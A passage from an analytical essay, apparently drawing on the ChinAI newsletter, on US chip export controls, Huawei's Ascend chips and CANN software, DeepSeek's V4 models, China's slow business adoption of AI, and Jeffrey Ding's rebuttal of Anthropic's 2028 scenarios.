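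Chinese chips were not yet an easy way around the US controls. *For some Chinese chips, "no end in sight"*, an article Ding translated for ChinAI, described chips that could not run the full version of DeepSeek's model. Many suppliers offered "distilled" versions, smaller models that are trained on the full model's answers and need much less powerful hardware. Ding warned that people comparing Chinese chips with Nvidia's often did not say which version they had used.

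The H20 filled the gap. ChinAI issue #305, *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, translated a report by the technology outlet Qbit AI on the rush to buy the chip, which Chinese companies had previously neglected. Tencent alone had ordered between 100,000 and 200,000. Qbit put the H20's performance at a tenth of the H100's but considered it "more than enough for inference". A model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory. A chip with fast memory can therefore handle inference well even if it calculates slowly. The US had limited the H20's calculation speed, which matters most in training, just as reasoning models were increasing the demand for inference.

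Qbit concluded that companies running models needed giant clusters less than companies training them did. Its main source was Yao Xin, chief executive of PPIO, which rents out computing power from more than 3,900 sites around China and was processing over 130 billion tokens a day. Yao had a commercial interest in promoting computing spread across many sites, and Ding told readers to keep his biases in mind. Yao also cited a test by DeepSeek researchers in which Huawei's Ascend 910C chip reached 60 percent of the H100's performance at inference. That was a respectable result for a Chinese chip, but it did not measure training performance.

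In April 2025 the US blocked the H20 too. It allowed sales again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue, but Beijing then halted purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*.

### The Beijing Cultural Review's verdict

ChinAI's readers also wanted to know what DeepSeek meant to Chinese intellectuals. The editorial in issue #308, from the influential journal *Beijing Cultural Review*, won by the largest margin Ding had seen in almost 20 rounds of reader voting. In its title, the journal accused the West of misjudging China's AI industry and so distorting global competition. Marianne Lu translated and analyzed the editorial in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*.

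The editors described two ways of developing AI. In their account, American investors, among them Peter Thiel, had played up rivalry with China, pushed for export controls and rushed out new technology with little regard for the public. DeepSeek, they said, had shown that progress didn't require enormous capital, and had given its models away, which let schools, hospitals and factories run AI cheaply on their own machines. The editors hoped that "collective action under socialism" would protect society from the damage AI might do to work and social ties.

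Ding found some of the comparisons "overly crude", and the account of the controls is the crudest part. Nvidia, the American company with the most money at stake, wanted to sell to China and welcomed the approval of the H200. DeepSeek is also an odd company to represent socialism. When it raised about $7.4 billion in 2026, Liang put up two-fifths of the money himself and gave outside investors no voting rights, as Jing Yang of The Information explained in Analyse Podcast's *How to Actually Read the China’s AI Ecosystem with Jing Yang*. The editorial's claims about openness were better supported. DeepSeek still publishes its models, and a Chinese clinic or factory can run them without sending its data to anyone.

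### V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on April 24, 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them at a time, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion. Both can take in a million tokens at once.

Ding covered the release three days later in issue #356, calling DeepSeek a "road builder". One of the two articles he translated was titled *Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek*. The issue included a table of different companies' improvements to attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. In its basic form, attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. A company short of chips therefore has a strong reason to find a method that needs less computation.

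V4 also had "full support" from Huawei's chips, Gordon (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. DeepSeek's own statement concerned inference, though much of the coverage treated the support as a sign that DeepSeek was leaving Nvidia behind. A separate team that included Huawei later used Ascend 910C chips for V4-Pro's post-training, which refines a model after its initial training on a large body of text, according to OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. That is progress, but post-training usually takes much less computing than the initial training. DeepSeek had reportedly tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips and given up because the chips were unreliable and exchanged data too slowly.

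Liang seems to consider the work on training unfinished. He told investors that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined a bolder claim by the delivery company Meituan that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

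V4 helped Huawei sell chips even without being trained on them. Major Chinese companies ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips in advance after learning that V4 would run on them, according to a Chinese report in ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026). Huawei may find it harder to make that many chips than to sell them, since it ran short of chips for its own PanGu-α model in 2021. It also tries to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links up to 8,192 Ascend 950s into a single machine.

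Yang found that DeepSeek had spent much of 2025 adapting its models and software to Huawei's chips on its own initiative, before Huawei knew about it. Many people had assumed that the government ordered DeepSeek to work with Huawei. If she is right, her finding is some of the best support for Ding's argument, because a leading lab put its engineers to work on a Chinese supplier's product without being told to. An order from Beijing would have suggested that the policy of self-reliance was responsible, with or without American controls.

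### What CANN does

Adapting a model to a new chip takes months because developers depend on software as well as the chip itself. Programmers usually write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch, where they specify operations such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Other software translates these into instructions for a particular chip, dividing the work among thousands of small processing units and keeping each supplied with data. If it does this badly, even an excellent chip sits idle much of the time.

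ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* explains that Nvidia has spent well over a decade adding libraries of finely tuned operations to CUDA, the software for its chips, and that developers who leave must rewrite much of their code and accept less mature replacements. A Chinese chip can therefore match an Nvidia chip's specifications and still lose customers. This is a more serious version of Huxiu's old complaint that China lacked its own foundations for AI.

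Huawei's equivalent is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). It includes libraries of operations for Ascend chips and a programming language, Ascend C, for writing new ones. Huawei has also built an adapter that lets developers run PyTorch code on Ascend chips. This was sensible, since developers were used to PyTorch and few had taken up Huawei's own framework, MindSpore.

DeepSeek exposed CANN's weaknesses by giving Huawei's customers a model they were eager to run. A Huawei executive acknowledged in Huawei's *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that customers had "raised many issues" with Ascend. Huawei officially responded at a summit on August 5, 2025, with a decision to make CANN open source so that outsiders could repair and extend it. In *Huawei is making its Ascend AI GPU software toolkit open-source*, Tom's Hardware expected CANN to need years to approach CUDA's maturity.

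Huawei has since taken a shortcut by making CANN more like CUDA. A new version organizes work on the chip in much the same way, so programmers can carry over more of what they know. Chinese technology companies planned to use the 950PR more widely partly for this reason, according to a Reuters report quoted by Wccftech. Ding devoted issue #361 to CANN soon afterwards. The software may prove to be the most lasting effect of the controls, because every operation that DeepSeek's engineers tune for Ascend remains available to other Chinese companies that need it, whereas smuggled chips wear out.

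### The lag in late 2026

V4 trailed the US models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on DeepSeek's own figures and was further behind on independent tests, according to AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves*. The difference between the two sets of results is a reason to distrust developers' own scores, as it was with WuDao and Ernie Bot. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggested that the model might have a large effect even if it never led on performance.

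Later versions did better, at least on some tasks. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported that the updated V4 Flash, which DeepSeek released in July, wrote code at close to the frontier level for pennies. Peng's *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (2026) noted that in September its successor, V4.1-Flash, narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding and computer tasks, though one such win doesn't mean that DeepSeek had caught up in general.

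Parekh (2026) estimates in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* that the overall American lead had grown from between three and six months to nine months by the end of November. Parekh is a technology commentator, and the figure is a judgment, not a test result. It falls within the range that Amodei gave in January 2025, so the lead may have shrunk and then recovered to about its earlier size. Months are also an incomplete measure, because a nine-month gap means more when models are improving quickly.

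According to Parekh, Chinese labs had previously stayed close to American ones by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, and training their models on the answers of American models. In November, Washington and the American labs acted against all three. A new US rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Earlier controls restricted where chips could be shipped, but Chinese labs could still use chips in countries such as Malaysia over the internet.

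Losing all three sources of help could widen the lag, as supporters of the controls intend. Chinese labs would also spend more money and engineering time on Huawei's chips, and would have to use them to train large models from scratch, the task for which the labs have found them least reliable.

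## Start-ups, engineers and the slow spread of AI in Chinese business

Better chips help labs train large models, but a hospital or bank that only wants to use a model also needs orderly records and engineers who can adapt the software to its work. Ding argues that China is short of both, and that this shortage matters more for its economic growth than the fact that its best models are months behind America's.

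### The diffusion deficit

Ding says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it invents well but is slow to adopt inventions, its own or foreign. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Ding (2023) cited an estimate that 93 percent of productivity gains in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. If that is roughly right, even the most inventive countries depend mainly on adoption.

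Ding's historical example is the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite and by 1970 spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), he cites a comparison of nine areas of technology that ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them. American analysts overestimated the Soviet economy because they focused on its inventions. People who doubt China can also focus too much on inventions. An essay in China Leadership Monitor criticized writers who expected China to fail in AI, as Japan had in computing, because China lacked fundamental breakthroughs.

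To measure China's deficit, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a UN agency's ranking of countries, into two groups. For example, research spending by a country's top three companies counted toward innovation, and links between universities and businesses toward diffusion. He then averaged each country's rankings, so lower numbers are better. The table adds two of his other measures.

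| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation indicators (2020) | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank, diffusion indicators (2020) | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank for access to and use of information technology (2017) | 83 | 16 |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference (2020–21) | 29 | 159 |

In 2026 he added that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong suppliers such as Alibaba Cloud.

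The differences are large, but most of the figures are old, and those in the table predate ChatGPT. China is also a middle-income country, and poorer countries generally use less technology per person, so some of the gap may reflect income. The university count is meant to show how widely a country can train ordinary AI engineers, but it doesn't account for how many each university trains. It also draws on CSRankings, a website whose lists of academics depend on volunteers, so it may miss Chinese universities.

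Ding was more positive in 2019, when he told the same commission about China's "comparative success in adopting business applications", according to CSET. By 2023 he treated the best-known successes, mobile payments and high-speed rail, as exceptions. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024), an academic journal article, makes the full case. Most of ChinAI's evidence on the question is more recent and comes from people trying to sell AI in China.

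### DeepSeek in a box

In early 2025, newspapers described a national rush to put DeepSeek's models into hospitals and government offices, and a Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" them by early March. These reports seemed to prove Ding wrong. ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, issue #321, translated an article by Erica Zhao of Leiphone, who reported that these customers had usually bought an "all-in-one machine", a server with DeepSeek already installed.

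Zhao asked many people in the industry about repeat customers and found one, a research institute that had bought two more machines. Sales inquiries fell from hundreds a day in March to little more than ten a day from April. Vendors had often announced that a machine was ready for some purpose before they began adapting it, which could take months. Many early buyers wanted to say they had adopted DeepSeek, and they paid little attention to the software. Large hospitals risked having more users than a machine could serve at once, while small ones had outdated computer systems. The vendors that sold the most already had good connections with state-owned buyers.

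The drop in inquiries is better evidence of weak demand than the lack of repeat orders, because a few months is a short time for a hospital to buy a second server. Zhao's article also leaves out people who used DeepSeek through an app or a cloud service. Some demand for the machines remained. The headline of ChinAI's full translation, *The latest notes on DeepSeek’s all-in-one machine*, reported that vendors were chasing scattered orders for cheaper models while the full-size version sold poorly.

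Ding wondered why customers were buying DeepSeek in a box when they could have subscribed to it online. One reason he gave was that Chinese businesses are not used to paying for software, partly because piracy was common in the 2000s.

### Start-ups in search of paying customers

ChinAI's *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups*, issue #328, from autumn 2025, describes the same reluctance. In it, the computer scientist Lily Li translated and analyzed an article by the business outlet TMTpost, which had interviewed twelve developers, five moderators of AI communities and seven investors. The interviewees generally thought that neither consumers nor companies in China would pay for AI software. Labor is relatively cheap, and most industries have not digitized enough to benefit. One developer said the consensus was to "launch products overseas", moving everyone to Singapore if necessary.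 The video generator Kling AI earned 70 percent of its $100 million in annual revenue abroad.

This fits what Leiphone heard about MiningLamp's market, where clients dislike paying for consulting. TMTpost's numbers are less reliable than its interviews. It reported that leading AI companies' recurring revenue was five to one hundred times higher in North America than in China, a range too wide to be much use. It also reported that Chinese AI companies had raised $82 billion in the first half of 2025. ChinAI translated that figure accurately, but a reader checked the source TMTpost cited and found $1.9 billion.

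Investors were competing for the same 200 or so people with the skills and connections to launch a successful AI product. DeepSeek, the best-known company, has since had no trouble finding money. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reported that it was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing. Such funding does little to help small companies whose customers won't pay.

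### The super-app contest

TMTpost's interviewees also complained that China's technology giants cared more about traffic on their existing platforms than about investing in AI. Within months the giants were spending heavily on chatbots, though still largely to win traffic. In February 2026 Ding translated an account by the business outlet *LatePost* of how ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were competing to build an AI "super-app", a single app where people could do most of what they do online (issue #345).

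Each company added its chatbot to a product people already used. Michigan Public (2026) reported that ByteDance put Doubao into Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and that Tencent put Yuanbao into WeChat and connected it to WeChat's payment system. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the station that Alibaba wanted its Qwen chatbot to be the starting point for everything people do online, such as booking a flight or a doctor's appointment. The companies used the Lunar New Year to recruit users. According to Sun's *The Romance of the Three Kingdoms During the Chinese New Year* (2026), Tencent offered 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) in cash gifts, and ByteDance built Doubao into the national broadcaster's New Year gala.

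Caixin Global (2026) reported that Doubao had 227 million monthly users by December 2025. That is fast diffusion, but Ding has always accepted that AI spreads quickly among Chinese consumers. The deficit he describes is in business adoption, and someone who uses Doubao to order lunch adds little to a factory's output. The distinction will be harder to maintain if the same apps spread at work. Jing Daily's *ByteDance folds AI tools Into Doubao super-app to fight Tencent* described a new ByteDance workplace product meant to compete with WorkBuddy, which led the sector with 21 million visits in June 2026.

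### Robots that cannot fold a towel

The people TMTpost interviewed were much more hopeful about hardware, where China has strong supply chains. Ding hears this view often, and he dedicated issue #372 to the man in every audience who asks about China's advantage in "embodied AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines). *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026) translates a *LatePost* investigation published around the time Unitree, China's best-known robot maker, listed its shares in Shanghai.

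The reporters described demonstrations that had gone badly. At a company worth over 20 billion yuan (almost $3 billion), a robot spent 15 minutes trying to fold a towel without finishing. At a bearing factory, another took 70 seconds to move a bearing from a tray to a nearby bin. The reporters judged that it would be useless there even if it were ten times as fast. A humanoid robot took 90 seconds to carry a box to a shelf and put an item down.

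Unitree's accounts are better evidence than the demonstrations because they cover a whole year of sales. Industrial uses made up less than 10 percent of its 2025 revenue, and half of that came from corporate tours. Research uses made up more than 70 percent. Many of the "research" buyers were new centers that record robots performing tasks and try to sell the recordings to robot companies as training data. One center bought 80 million yuan worth of robots and resold some to schools. An executive joked that any robot will sell at least 500 units because 500 competitors will buy one to study.

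Local state-owned companies often invest in a robot maker, set up a data center with it and then buy its robots. In one company's prospectus, four of the five largest customers were local governments or had links to the state. A robot maker can therefore report rising sales before anyone has found a practical use for its product.

Unitree's sales weaken the idea that robots are already making up for slow adoption elsewhere. Factories may still want its robots later, since research labs are natural first customers for a new machine. Unitree spent 145 million yuan (about $21 million) on research and development in 2025, very little for a company that still has to make its robots useful.

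### Where the engineers come from

Microsoft opened the laboratory that became Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in 1998, and for years it was one of the best places to train for a job in Chinese AI. Its alumni include Wang Jian, who built Alibaba's cloud business, Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, and Tang Xiao'ou, a founder of SenseTime. Sun Jian helped invent one of the most widely used neural network designs at the lab before he became chief scientist of Megvii.

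Chinese labs now depend less on researchers trained abroad. Stanford HAI examined the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five main papers and found that more than half had never left China for study or work. The Hoover Institution (2026) extended the analysis to 356 authors, including those on the V4 paper, and found the same. Most of those who had trained in the US had returned to China, and those who had stayed longer were not noticeably more likely to remain. These figures may understate foreign influence, since someone who had worked for Microsoft in Beijing would presumably count as never having left.

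DeepSeek's researchers are an elite, but Ding's diffusion deficit depends on the much larger number of engineers who could make a model work in an insurance office. In early 2025, his talent check-in, issue #302, translated a report by the research institute of Liepin, a recruitment platform. That July, Liepin put China's shortage of AI workers at more than five million, with demand up 37 percent in a year (Lin, 2025). By January 2026, it reported that demand for algorithm engineers had risen 56 percent and that AI skills added about 78,000 yuan ($11,000) to an average annual salary (Caixin Global, 2026). People returning from abroad made up 10.7 percent of the talent pool.

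Liepin makes money from recruitment, so it has reason to emphasize a shortage. Its figures also only partly support Ding's argument. Too few engineers will slow diffusion, as he predicts, but employers who raise pay for AI skills are evidently trying to adopt the technology.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

If AI spreads slowly, a small Chinese lag, or even a Chinese lead, would matter less. Anthropic took the opposite position in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published on May 14, 2026. It described one scenario in which the US has a commanding lead and another in which Chinese developers keep pace with American ones, which results in "authoritarian AI leadership". Anthropic wanted the US to do more to keep restricted chips from Chinese labs.

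The paper is urgent in tone because it assumes that AI diffuses quickly. Anthropic argued that when a model learns to find software vulnerabilities or coordinate a swarm of drones, the government that controls it can use that ability "in weeks, not years". If so, a gap of a few months could matter a great deal, and a rival that closed it would be dangerous almost at once.

Ding replied in ChinAI issue #360, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding, a regular churchgoer, compared Anthropic's certainty to religious dogma and listed seven assumptions he considered unfounded. The three most important concern speed and adoption.

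He first rejected the idea that transformative AI is about two years away and that the competition will be decided in that time. He had heard such forecasts since 2017, and noted that Amodei had named 2026 or 2027 in their earlier exchange over chip controls. But a scenario set in 2028 doesn't necessarily push that date back, since it could describe what happens after such systems arrive.

Ding's second objection was that general-purpose technologies spread slowly. He had studied more than ten of them for his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. His recent example was an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and their main job became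 designing the conditions in which AI agents worked. Ding asked how long it would take a whole economy or army to reorganize in this way.

Third, he denied that China would adopt AI better than the US if their models were equally good. Besides the figures on cloud computing, he cited his own forthcoming research, which finds that China lags well behind the US in sharing technology, facilities and staff between military and civilian industry.

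The other four objections vary in quality. Ding made a good case that two scenarios are too few and that national AI systems are not so separate. The American company Perplexity, for instance, offers subscribers the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. On safety, he cited a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which more competition does not always increase the danger. He was less convincing on the charge that Chinese labs depend on copying American models' answers. He mainly questioned whether a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle a book piracy case should be making that charge. He accepted "some validity" in the claim that Beijing would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, but found the relevant Chinese rules ambiguous.

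That concession points to a gap in his argument. The spread of electricity is a reasonable guide to how AI might change logistics, but a poor guide to how it might change hacking, because a small team with one very good model can look for weaknesses in another country's power grid without waiting for thousands of businesses to adopt AI. Ding (2023) had told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his research had "less bearing" on how AI might affect national security through channels other than economic growth.

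A reader who had learned a lot from Ding's book raised a different objection, that issue #360 seemed "dismissive" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Ding had mentioned the possibility and answered it with the OpenAI example. That example shows that people had to reorganize their work around AI, but it is little evidence of how fast the models will improve.

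### Progress and adoption since May

Evidence on the models' progress has mostly favored Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by the evaluator METR in November 2026, reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could do some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. It is less clear whether AI is causing this acceleration. In October, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of its code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

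Evidence on adoption in China is more mixed. MERICS, a German research institute, describes local use of language models as high, though hardware problems hinder wider deployment. In *China is betting on spreading AI*, Choyleva (2026) argues that China can pursue frontier AI while deploying it widely. Fortune (2026) reported that local governments were subsidizing one-person companies that build AI agents. It also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity by 2030, roughly three times what the world's data centers are expected to need. Cheap, plentiful electricity would help China run models on a large scale, but Ding's indicators do not include it.

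Chinese policymakers seem to agree with Ding that spreading AI matters most. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that they aimed to spread it through industries and public services, not to build artificial general intelligence. Their "AI Plus" program includes a 90 percent adoption target. Ding praised the analyst Matt Sheehan for checking with several contacts whether the target applied to the whole economy or only to six priority sectors. Official announcements can come long before actual adoption, as the 72 "fully deployed" local governments showed.

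A fair test of the deficit would compare how much Chinese and American companies now use AI in their work, and none of this evidence does that. Rapid progress in models could also speed up adoption, in which case a lag in models would delay adoption too. Zhao's vendors needed months to adapt and debug their machines, and an agent that can do more than a day's skilled software work could take over some of that. But a better agent would not make a hospital director willing to pay for software, or supply records that a small clinic had never digitized.
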